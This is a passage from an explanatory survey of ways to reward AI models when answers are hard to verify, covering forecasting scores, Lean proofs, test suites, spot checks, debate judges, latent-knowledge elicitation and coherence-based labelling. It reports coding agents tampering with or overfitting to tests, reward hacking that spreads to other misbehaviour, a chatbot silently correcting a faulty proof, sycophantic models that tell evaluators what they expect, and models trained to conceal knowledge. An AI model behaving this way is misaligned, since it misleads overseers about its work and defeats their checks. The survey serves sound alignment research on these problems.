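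Another difficulty is that events in the same period are correlated. Suppose the answers to a hundred questions all depend on one election, and the election is a coin toss. Answering 50% to everything gives a Brier score of 0.25 per question, where lower is better. Betting everything on one candidate scores either 0 or 1, which averages 0.5. But a developer who tests many forecasters and keeps the one with the best score will probably keep one that gambled and won. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a human forecasting contest who admitted to structuring the answers to improve the chance of coming first. The Brier score is proper only if the reward is the score itself rather than a prize for coming first.

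### Forecasts that change the outcome, and questions without one

*Future-as-Label* assumes that outcomes are independent of the model. That holds for past events, but may not hold once people act on the forecasts. Suppose a published forecast of 50% for a bank run leaves the chance at 50%, while a forecast of 95% frightens enough depositors to make it 95%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the average Brier score is 0.25 for the first and less than 0.05 for the second. Lower scores are better, so the Brier score favours the forecaster who causes the panic and makes the outcome easier to predict.

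The tutoring study described at the start has the opposite problem. If the school heeds the warning about dropout, it will never run the original study, so no result will show whether the warning was right. Questions about what would have happened otherwise don't resolve, and neither do questions about values, such as whether the school should have spent the money on a laboratory instead. Designers can sometimes find a substitute question that does resolve, such as whether a panel of experts will approve the plan next month. But then the outcome is itself a verdict, and the reviewer does best by predicting the panel's prejudices.

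Han and colleagues filter out any question that can't be objectively resolved, which is sensible for training a forecaster. But this means the reward never applies to the questions supervisors most need help with. Its usefulness for those questions depends on whether the training carries over to them, or on markets that can pay traders without the question being resolved.

### Proofs that a machine can check

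Mathematics has an external result that comes without delay, noise or influence. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write statements and proofs precisely enough for a small program, the kernel, to check every step. A model that writes such a proof can earn a reward of 1 if the kernel accepts it and 0 if it doesn't.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math finished a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups of symmetries. The original proof is about 15,000 pages long, spread over more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of AI agents under human direction rewrote it in 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of code. Most of the errors they found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints in tables, but 34 departures from the published record were serious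 enough to need resolving.

The most substantial one concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps show that no simple group is missing from the list. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains that the 1986 proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is still true, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe a different proof of it in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The faulty argument had been part of the accepted literature for forty years, so human judges had good reason to trust it, and a protocol that rewarded proofs based on their verdict would have given it full reward.

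The case also shows that although a checker's acceptance establishes that the formal statement is true, its rejection establishes only that this particular proof doesn't work. The 1986 argument would have earned no reward, even though its conclusion was true and decades of useful work were built on it.

Even when Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement may not be the one that anyone meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and the two lines don't exclude it, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample, but the statement still compiles. Anthropic's Lean proof of the theorem, which Asher (2026) examines in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, includes the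 explicit condition that all three numbers are positive, which a reader can confirm at a glance.

Few statements are that short. The one that Axiom proved depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, nobody is known to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that fit no general family. The post describes the proof as the best evidence that the definitions are right. This is reasonable because a mistake that left a group off the list would probably make the theorem false, and so impossible to prove. But a mistake that made the list too broad would make the theorem easier to prove, and the kernel would still accept the proof.

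The formal proof may also differ from the written one it accompanies. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and told it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 at *x* = 0. The chatbot corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid proof, so someone who saw only the checker's approval would have thought the original argument was sound.

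Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper needs control of four extra derivatives, and the closest Lean version needs five. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, but say it doesn't show that the paper's steps are correct. If people are to learn from a model's written explanation, something other than the Lean kernel has to check it.

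Proof checkers can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsense proof that passed because of a flaw in Lean, which its developers quickly fixed. Lean can list the axioms that a proof depends on, and this proof's list included one that required trusting the compiler as well as the kernel. A careful reader would have noticed that axiom, but a training program that checked only whether Lean accepted the proof would have rewarded it.

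### Tests that models learn to pass

Most software has no formal proof, so developers reward coding models for passing tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected output. A test suite covers only a few cases. If it checks a sorting program on three lists, a program that recognises those lists and prints stored answers will pass.

Models also change the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) examined coding agents' attempts at software tasks and found that in 3.7% of attempts, the agents tampered with the part of a test that decides what counts as correct. In 30%, they fitted their code too closely to the tests they could see. The researchers had already made the environment harder to cheat in. Attempts with tampering passed 47% of the time and overfitted attempts 52%, compared with 60% for all attempts, possibly because agents take such shortcuts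 when a problem is too difficult for them. Even so, about half of these attempts passed, and a supervisor would want to look at them more closely.

It's hard to tell from a passed test whether an agent cheated, so *ImpossibleBench* (2025) altered coding tasks to make them impossible to pass honestly. Any pass was then proof of cheating. The leading models of the time cheated often, and stronger models generally cheated more.

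Researchers disagree about whether training makes this worse. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites experiments in which random errors in up to 20% of a checker's results hardly affected what models learned. It also cites a comparison suggesting that models could already write the same wrong programs before training. Other experiments it cites found that training amplified cheating and that systematic errors could make learning stall or collapse. The two sets of results may be compatible. If a checker makes random mistakes on 10% of solutions, right solutions still get an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1. But if a test suite always misses the same trick, solutions that use it get the full reward every time.

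*Wrong the Same Way* found that models cheated more when the same cheat worked on a wider range of problems. The effect vanished when each problem had its own copy of the model, which kept a trick learned on one problem from spreading to others. Kenton and colleagues suspected something similar of their frozen judge, whose weaknesses seemed to be much the same on every question.

The habit may also spread beyond tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whom *Wrong the Same Way* also cites, found that models that learned to hack their rewards in realistic training went on to misbehave in other ways. A weak test can therefore do more harm than letting through a few bad programs, which gives developers a reason to look at how a model passed. *The Verification Horizon* proposes a monitor that checks what information the agent used in each attempt and corrects the reward if a pass looks suspicious.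 The reward then depends on the monitor as well as the tests, so an agent that cheats has to fool both.

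## Checking some answers to discipline the rest

A proof checker can examine every proof, but few supervisors have the resources for an outside check on every forecast, research plan or code review. They can instead check a few answers, so that the risk of a check gives the model a reason to be honest in the rest. This can work with surprisingly few checks, as long as the model can't identify the answers that nobody will ever check.

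### How many checks honesty needs

Suppose an answerer gains *g* by cheating, loses *L* if a check catches it, and faces a check with probability *p*. Cheating then earns *g* − *pL* more than honesty on average, so it has no advantage when *pL* is at least *g*. If *g* is 1, checking 5% of answers is enough when *L* is 20, and checking 1% is enough when *L* is 100. Goel and Faltings (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Trust*, compare this to ticket inspections on public transport, where rare checks need steep fines.

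Penalties for human workers soon reach a limit. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spot Check Equivalence* that in most real settings nobody can be paid less than nothing. A grader who earns 4 per essay can lose at most 4, so if guessing saves effort worth 1, the organiser has to check a quarter of the essays.

A training program can give a reward of −20, but it can cancel the penalty by dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, the same step that made the Polymarket forecasters overconfident. Suppose a model writes one honest and one cheating answer to each question, and the developers check 5% of the questions. The cheating answer then gets an advantage of +1 on 95% of questions and −1 on the rest, however large the penalty, so the model learns to cheat. If the program subtracts the mean without dividing, the size of the penalty matters and the formula holds again.

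### When agreement makes checking more expensive

The protocol also has to reward the answers that nobody checks. It can pay a flat fee for them, or it can use peer prediction, a family of rewards based on agreement with other participants who answered the same question. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) compared the two and found, in the words of their subtitle, that "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse", even though a flat fee ignores the information in the other participants' answers.

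Gao and colleagues' main example is a class of students who grade each other's essays. A student can read an essay carefully, which takes effort and gives a noisy but useful impression of its quality, or just glance at its length or formatting, which takes no effort. In the extreme case they analyse, the glance carries no information about quality, but every student who glances sees the same thing. A teaching assistant grades a random share *p* of the essays, and on those essays the students' reward depends on how closely their grades match the assistant's. On the rest, the students receive either a flat fee or a peer-prediction score.

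With the flat fee, careful grading is each student's best policy, whatever the others do, once *p* reaches

*c* / (*h* − *l*),

where *c* is the cost of reading carefully, and *h* and *l* are the average rewards on a checked essay for careful and glancing students. This is the earlier formula again, with noisy checks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the grades are pass or fail, a match earns 1, and the effort of reading carefully is equivalent to losing 0.1. Careful grades match the assistant's 80% of the time, and grades given after a glance match 50% of the time. The assistant then has to grade a third of the essays. Now suppose that, instead of the flat fee, students earn 1 for agreeing with another student. Careful students agree with each other 70% of the time, and students who only glance always agree with each other.

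| Share of essays checked | Each student's average reward if all read carefully | Each student's average reward if all glance |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Two thirds | 0.67 | 0.67 |

So adding the peer score doubles the number of checks needed before careful grading is as good for the class as glancing.

The theorem covers any peer-prediction score under which glancing together would be stable, and at least as rewarding as careful grading, if reading took no effort and nobody checked. With such a score, the combined scheme never needs fewer checks than the flat fee. It also guarantees less, only that careful grading is the best equilibrium for the group, not that it is each student's best policy whatever the others do. Gao and colleagues found that the condition held, under mild further assumptions, for every peer-prediction method they knew of that works without advance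 knowledge of how people's impressions are distributed. Under a flat fee, a student has to consider only the assistant's checks, whereas a reward for agreement also gives each student a reason to glance if the rest of the class does.

Xu and colleagues argue that the subtitle needs qualifying. The theorem holds the size of the rewards fixed, so the designer can't reduce the number of checks by raising the penalty. It also adds rewards up task by task, which rules out prizes for ranking highly. They also point out that the theorem's condition already makes peer scores worthless as a substitute for checks, so it's unsurprising that the scores don't help. In their simulations, lazy workers answered at random instead of all giving the same answer, and pay depended on rank. At one level of effort, scoring workers on simple agreement with a peer motivated them better than checking 60% of the tasks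 would have.

Which assumption fits AI systems better depends on how alike the systems are. Copies of one model will probably detect the same easily judged features, such as length or a confident tone, which is close to the case Gao and colleagues analysed. Xu and colleagues accept that such signals are a serious problem, and mention people who label chatbot replies by how authoritative they sound.

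Goel and Faltings use peers differently, to assess many workers with a small number of known answers. A few workers do tasks with known answers, which shows how accurate they are. Their answers to new tasks then help to estimate the accuracy of other workers who do the same tasks, and those workers help to assess others in turn. In a simulation, giving five workers 30 tasks with known answers was enough to start a chain covering 780 workers. Suppose the first worker is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no tasks, and a second agrees with the first on 68% of them. If their mistakes are independent, the second worker must also be right 80% of the time, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. But if the two workers share some mistakes and agree on 80% of the tasks, the same calculation wrongly puts the second worker's accuracy at 100%.

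Designers can also make the chance of a check depend on the reports themselves, which Gao and colleagues suggested as a way to catch groups that coordinate on something irrelevant. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) develops this idea by varying the chance of a check with the number of students who gave each grade.

### Questions that nobody can check

These schemes work only if the answerer doesn't know which answers will be checked. Goel and Faltings warn that workers can learn to recognise the known-answer tasks when an organiser reuses them. Their guarantee also assumes that each worker treats every task in a batch the same way.

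Suppose developers can check only a fifth of their questions, and they check a quarter of those, or 5% of the total. If the model can't distinguish the checkable questions from the rest, a penalty of 20 still outweighs a gain of 1. If it can, it faces a 25% chance of being checked on a fifth of the questions and no chance on the rest, where the size of the penalty makes no difference. A capable model could often distinguish them, because a supervisor can run a program but can't look up whether a line of research will prove fruitful in twenty years.

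A trained model may not weigh the risk of a check each time, though. Training has shaped its habits by the time anyone uses it, and the answers it gives in use may earn no reward. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use this to distinguish their problem from the design of auctions and other incentive schemes. An auction draws out a bidder's real valuation by actually handing over the object, whereas developers want a model they can simply ask. If rewards on the checkable questions produce a general habit of honesty, it will cover the uncheckable ones as well, but the same rewards could also produce a different habit.

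### The honest answerer and the evaluation simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. The aim is to train a model to report what it knows, including things its developers cannot see.

Friedl and colleagues state the problem precisely using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions and diamonds for rewards. An arrow into a decision means the decider has that information. A fact is observable for someone who has direct access to it when deciding, and latent otherwise. For example, Neptune's position was latent for the astronomers who inferred it from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and became observable for Johann Galle when he found the planet with a telescope in 1846.

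In their main example, a model receives a weather report with the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. The station has no instrument for sunshine. The diagram has arrows from sunshine to the measurements, because sunshine affects them, but it can't have an arrow from sunshine to the reward, because the developers don't observe sunshine. The developers can compare an answer about the temperature with the report, but to reward answers about sunshine, they have to rely on their own best guess.

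Suppose the developers assume that dry, calm days are sunny, and this holds on every day used in training. Later the wind gauge jams at zero. The model detects the fault and infers that one day is probably windy and overcast, but the developers trust the report.

| Day | Report | Sky | Developers' guess | Honest answerer | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Dry, calm | Sunny | Sunny | Sunny | Sunny |
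| Training | Wet, windy | Overcast | Overcast | Overcast | Overcast |
| After the gauge jams | Dry, calm | Overcast | Sunny | Overcast | Sunny |

The honest answerer states whatever it considers most likely, while the evaluation simulator states whatever it expects the evaluator to believe. The two have identical records in training, and when the simulator's answer is wrong, the developers would prefer it to the honest answerer's.

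Honesty in this sense does not require always being right. A football referee who follows a linesman's call is honest even on the rare occasion when the linesman is mistaken. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, honest answers and true answers coincide for a sufficiently capable model with enough information to settle the question. Rewarding true answers would then reward honest ones, provided the evaluator could always recognise the truth.

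If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, every model that earns the maximum reward is an evaluation simulator. Suppose the developers had marked some foggy training days as sunny because the weather was dry and calm. A model that answered "overcast" would have lost reward on each of those days. Random mistakes don't have this effect.

The impossibility theorem concerns evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. With such an evaluator, a training method that selects models only by how well they do in training may produce the evaluation simulator, which matches the evaluator's opinion in every situation. Because the evaluator is always right in training, all the simulator's training answers are true, and it gets the same reward as the honest answerer. A method that uses only answers and rewards has no basis for choosing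 between them.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem rules out certainty, but it doesn't show that the bad outcome is likely. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two models if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. A method that produced the honest model 99 times in 100 could still be indifferent in this sense. Their argument also applies to any two goals that lead to the same behaviour in training and different behaviour afterwards.

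The practical issue is which habit training tends to produce. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) cites evidence that neural networks learn simpler rules first, but it isn't obvious which rule is simpler here. The honest answerer needs only its knowledge of the weather, while the simulator also needs to understand the developers. But a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so predicting what people would say may be easy for it.

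Some of the theorem's assumptions make the problem look easier than it is. It assumes that the model and the developers divide the world into the same set of facts, that every question has a clear meaning, and that the evaluator correctly understands how the world works and goes wrong only for lack of information. Other assumptions narrow the results. The result about predictable mistakes requires that answers affect nothing except the reward, which would exclude a forecast that starts a bank run.

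The theorem also requires some situation outside the training set in which the evaluator would be wrong. If developers could check any question with enough effort, they could check a few drawn at random from the whole range, including the hardest. In the weather example, they could send someone to look at the sky on random days, and keep doing so after the gauge jams. A few of these checks would distinguish the two answerers, which thousands of comparisons with the thermometer would never do. This doesn't help with questions that nobody can check, however much effort they make.

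Methods that look inside a model also fall outside the theorem, which covers only training that depends on behaviour. If researchers could read a model's beliefs from its internal activity, they could reward it for reporting them. Friedl and colleagues leave this to future work. It would work only if the readings stayed accurate while they were used to train the model.

It may also be possible to get knowledge out of a model that isn't honest. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model, for instance, gave replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The researchers compared methods that examine a model's internals with methods that use only its outputs. In the most effective methods, which used only outputs, the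 researchers wrote the opening words of a reply and the model revealed the secret as it continued. The researchers could tell when a guess was right because they had planted the secrets, but nobody could tell with real latent knowledge.

Harris and colleagues told a model during training how reliable its evaluator was. The model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. The reward for endorsing a wrong answer varied from 0.5 to 1.5, while the reward for rejecting one was always 1. A label in each prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, the researchers tested the model with a label it had never seen, for an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all. It endorsed 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels.

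Six of the nine training runs behind this average learned to follow the label, and the other three remained as sycophantic as the original model. The runs differed only in their random seed, so one behaviour-based method produced both kinds of model, much as the theorem allows. The test was also fairly easy, because some of the evaluators in training already rewarded rejecting wrong answers more than endorsing them. The model had to continue a pattern it had seen, which is easier than being honest about something no evaluator could recognise.

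### A judge that practises on known answers

The debate agenda from New York University and Anthropic uses the known answers to train the judge instead of the debaters, before the judge moves on to harder questions. Anthropic reported experiments on the first half of this plan in an autumn 2023 progress update.

In a reading comprehension task, two copies of a model based on Claude 2 read a passage hidden from the judge, and each argued for one of two answers without seeing the other's argument. The judge saw only the question, the answers and the arguments, with marks showing which quotations a program had found in the passage. The debaters' reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured one answer over the other. The researchers trained the judge on the correct answers to 1,586 questions and tested it on 500 others.

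| Training step | Judge that reads the arguments | Judge that sees only the question and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The comparison judge in the last column trained on the same questions but got no better on new ones, which suggests that the other judge had learned something about weighing arguments. That judge's improvement is modest, and with 500 questions each figure could easily be off by a couple of points. Differences in the debaters' skill still affected its accuracy a good deal, though less after training. There was also no strong sign that it became more accurate as both debaters improved, which debate would need to keep up with better models.

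All 500 test questions were of the same type as the training questions. As a next step, Anthropic proposed freezing the judge, moving to a different task and continuing to train only the debaters. Friedl and colleagues' argument also applies to this judge. A judge that had learned to recognise sound arguments and one that had learned to prefer the side with more verified quotations might do equally well on hidden passages. Preferring the side with more verified quotations would be useless on a task without passages to quote from.

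Later projects have trained judges in other ways but mostly haven't tried this step. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on people's verdicts from earlier debates, without using known answers. Before fine-tuning, the model agreed with a lone adviser 72% of the time, although the adviser defended the right answer only half the time. Fine-tuning made the model more accurate and its confidence more realistic, but these debates were again about hidden passages. Kenton and colleagues contrast their frozen judge with a 2025 project by Lang and colleagues, who fine-tuned the weak supervisor on material from the strong debaters.

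A trained judge can also become outdated when the debaters change. *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026) describes a system for detecting scam videos in which one side argues that a video is a scam, the other argues that it isn't, and a judge learns from labelled examples. If the judge practised only on example debates written by a teacher, it would later face a trained debater that argues differently. Practising on that debater's arguments about its own training videos might not solve the problem, because the debater might argue differently about new videos. The researchers therefore split the training videos in half, trained a debater on each half, and had each debater argue about the half it hadn't seen. The judge learned from these debates, the teacher's debates, and some videos with no debate.

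That training prepares the judge for one debater. In Anthropic's plan, the debaters would continue training against the frozen judge, so their arguments would become less and less like the ones it was trained on. The proposed test would use a new task that also has known answers, so researchers could check whether the judge remained accurate. They would have to assume this on a task without known answers.

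## Labels chosen because they fit together

Spot checks and trained judges both need some questions that somebody can settle. When there are none, a developer can still measure how well a model's answers to different questions fit together. Internal Coherence Maximization, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025, labels a whole dataset this way without any human labels. A developer can then train a model directly on those labels or use them to train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

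### An earlier method that used only logic

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried a simpler idea called contrast-consistent search. It takes a question such as whether cats are mammals and shows it to a model twice, once with the answer yes and once with the answer no. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, gives each version a probability of being true. If these are *p*⁺ for yes and *p*⁻ for no, training the probe minimises

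(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalises the probe for giving both answers 50%. Across five models and ten datasets, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels. The formula doesn't determine which of the probe's two groups is "true" and which is "false", so the researchers used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

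Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property satisfies the formula. Burns and colleagues had hoped that few things other than truth would. Suppose half of the questions end with the word "banana". A probe that gives *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 for those questions, and the reverse for the rest, gets a perfect score of zero, even though its outputs depend only on the last word of each question.

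Farquhar and colleagues then tested this by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. Many of the probes learned to detect the added word perfectly but were no better than chance at telling good reviews from bad ones. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice about the film, the probes learned to detect her opinion. They predicted that more sophisticated methods would also have trouble separating a model's knowledge from a character's beliefs.

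### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization adds the requirement that a model should be able to predict each label from all the others. The score for a labelled dataset *D* is

*U*(*D*) = α × Σ log *P*(label | item, all the other labelled items) − *I*(*D*).

The sum over all items measures mutual predictability. *P* comes from a pretrained model (one trained only to continue text), given the other items and their labels. *I*(*D*) counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other, and α sets the balance between the two parts.

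Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 can't both be true, and neither can claims 3 and 4. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the other three | Contradictions | Score if α = 1 | Score if α = 50 |
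|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | 0 | −0.4 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | 0 | −2.0 | −102.2 |
| True, false, false, true | 0.30 | 0 | −4.8 | −240.8 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | 2 | −2.2 | −12.3 |

The third set of labels favours lying in one pair and correct code in the other, so the label on one pair does little to help predict the label on the other. The second set consistently reverses the idea of harmlessness, which breaks no rule of logic. It scores worse than the first only because the model has learned from human writing how people use the word "harmless".

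The bottom row shows why the score needs a consistency term. A model that has read a long run of items labelled "true" will confidently predict "true" for the next one, so giving every item the same label makes the labels very predictable. In this example, the two contradictions are enough to keep that labelling from scoring highest when α is 1, but not when α is 50, the value that Wen and colleagues start from. They also found that maximising the score left many contradictions in place, so their search removes contradictions directly. Without a consistency rule, the search almost always gave every comparison of chatbot replies the same label.

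### How the search works

A thousand items with two possible labels each can be labelled in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, far too many to try. The search therefore builds up the labels gradually:

1. It labels a few items at random, usually eight, and removes any contradictions.
2. It picks another item, with a strong preference for unlabelled ones that have a logical connection to an item it has already labelled. It can also return to an item and relabel it.
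3. It gives the item whichever label the model finds most probable after reading the others.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, it compares the consistent ways of labelling both items and keeps the one with the highest score.
5. If the total score has risen, it keeps the change. If the score has fallen by δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(−δ/*T*).

The "temperature" *T* starts at 10 and falls during the search. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the first step but only 2% at the thousandth. Keeping some changes that lower the score early on helps the search escape a bad start.

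In the four-claim example, suppose the search begins with one random label, which wrongly marks claim 1 as true. It will probably check claim 2 next because the two are connected. The model has learned that people consider honesty harmless, so it labels claim 2 true, which contradicts the label on claim 1. The search can resolve this by changing either label to false. Changing claim 1 scores higher, so the search corrects its first label. The model then reads that honesty is more harmless than lying, and labels claim 3 false and claim 4 true.

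In the experiments, the search needed two to four steps per item. Accuracy dropped only moderately even when Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong. But starting with random labels for the whole dataset often left the search stuck with bad labels.

### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues trained Llama models on labels from different sources and compared their accuracy on new items.

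| Task | Correct labels | GPT-4o's labels | Coherent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Judging answers to questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 65.5% (one annotator's labels) | 65.2% | 68.0% |

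The coherent labels came within about a point of the correct ones on the first three tasks and did better than an ordinary annotator's labels on the fourth.

They also trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model labelled which output was more helpful, harmless and honest in each of 5,000 pairs. Real conversations are too long for thousands of them to fit into one prompt, so the researchers divided the pairs into groups, trained a copy of the model on all but one group, and used it to relabel the remaining group. They trained a reward model on the final labels, then trained the assistant against it for 250,000 episodes. They trained a second assistant the same way, using production-quality human labels.

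The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code, and learned up to two and a half times as fast. The scores came from another reward model, which Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus, so they measure how well each assistant met the company's existing standard. People also wrote the criterion the labels followed. Wen and colleagues say people would still have to check that a model interprets such a criterion as intended.

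The method can't teach a model a preference the model has no reason to guess, according to the paper that introduced it. In a dataset of paired poems built to test this, the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but the model was told only to judge which poem was better. The resulting labels were no better than random guesses.

Good human labels also beat coherent ones on some tasks. With 5,000 examples, a reward model based on the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku did slightly better with coherent labels than with human ones, but one based on Claude 4 Sonnet did worse with coherent labels on average. On two difficult test sets where most of the reward models were close to guessing, the Sonnet model trained on human labels reached 66%. Wen and colleagues expect coherent labels to do better once models far exceed people at a task. That is plausible, since their method easily beat the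 human annotators on the blog posts, but the blog posts are only one task.

### How much of the gain needs the full method

Some of these results are weaker than they look. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues reported on simpler methods with the same datasets in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. Showing a model a few randomly labelled examples closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. The examples showed the model what kind of task it was doing, though their random labels can't have taught it the answers.

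A method called bootstrapping did better. The model labels some items, then reads those labels as examples before labelling more. With contradictions removed after each round, this recovered 83% to 100% of the gap. Bootstrapping does not search for the most mutually predictable set of labels, although feeding a model its own labels may make them more mutually predictable anyway. It is also much faster.

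Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing the original method. When they ran the published code on the chatbot comparisons, the labels reached about 75% accuracy, then fell to 46% before the search had finished 256 items. Stopping at the peak would have required correct labels to measure accuracy during the search.

They also found that correct answers had leaked into the TruthfulQA experiment through the consistency rule, which made the model give the same label to all answers that shared a correct label. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government, and the model had to label the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all true or all false. A model that can identify Rome as a capital can then reject all four, even if it has no information about Saint Petersburg. The 90.9% accuracy on that task is therefore poor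 evidence that coherence alone is enough to identify true answers.

More data didn't close the gap with training on correct labels either. With correct labels, increasing the training set from about 2,000 items to about 30,000 raised accuracy by around ten points. Most of the methods that use less compute gained less or nothing, and some fell to between 50% and 55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test the full method on the larger set. They suggest that a model trained on a small set mainly draws on what it can already do, while a model trained on a large set also learns something new, for which it needs outside labels.

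### When coherence matters more than accuracy

A June 2026 study of opinions, *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, makes a stronger case for coherence itself. Mahbub, Pei and Feng wanted a model to answer as people from a particular country or political group would. For each of 13 countries, a pretrained Llama model used Internal Coherence Maximization to guess the most common answers to a set of survey questions. A chat version of the model then used those guesses as examples to predict answers to other questions.

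On GlobalOpinionQA, the survey of countries, the coherent guesses led to 71.7% accuracy and the real survey answers to 71.2%. On a survey of American political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. Real answers did slightly better on two other benchmarks, one on which style of reply a user prefers and one that scores free-form answers.

For comparison, the researchers randomly altered the coherent guesses to produce labels that were equally accurate but fitted together less well. Accuracy on new questions fell by about eight points on both surveys. For countries, the altered labels worked no better than giving the model no examples. Wen and colleagues had also found, on their own tasks, that coherent labels beat equally accurate labels with random errors.

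A likely reason is that the errors in a coherent set follow a pattern. Suppose 30 out of 100 guesses about a country are wrong. If all 30 errors come from overestimating how religious the country is, a model can still learn a single, slightly mistaken picture of its people. If the errors are scattered, no single picture fits all the examples. This makes coherent labels good for teaching a model, but the model will learn a mistake that runs through them just as well as it would learn the truth.

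The labels were less reliable for some groups. They did not significantly improve predictions for Nigeria or Russia, and they made predictions for Brazil worse. A small model, OLMo-3-7B, did worse with coherent examples than with none on three of the four benchmarks.

For the three countries with the lowest accuracy, Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain, Mahbub and colleagues added real answers to the four questions on which the model was least certain. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by 33 points to 70%, compared with only 42% when they added real answers to four randomly chosen questions. In all three countries, the coherence score fell as accuracy rose, so the most coherent set of guesses was not the most accurate. Mahbub and colleagues attribute such failures to populations having little presence in the training data, which may be right for Nigeria but would be surprising for Britain.

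For opinions, the aim is to reproduce what a group believes, whether or not it is true. Coherence maximisation could recover the typical views of either Democrats or Republicans from the same model, depending on which group the prompt named. Each set of views is coherent, though the two conflict. When the aim is truth, nothing in the score prevents the search from settling on one of these sets instead of the true answers.

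### Features that are easier to detect than truth

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested this. They used bootstrapping instead of Internal Coherence Maximization because it needed much less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy. They also tested contrast-consistent search and a method that finds the direction in which a model's internal activity varies most.

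Another method was easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains on easy questions with known answers in the hope that what the model learns will carry over to hard ones. Here, the researchers trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to everything else.

In the first test, a model had to pick which of two solutions to a school maths problem was correct. The prompt attributed one of the answers, chosen at random, to a professor. Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Changing the punctuation of one solution lowered accuracy by less than five points for most methods, and changing its tense by less than two. The professor's opinion was presumably more prominent to the model.

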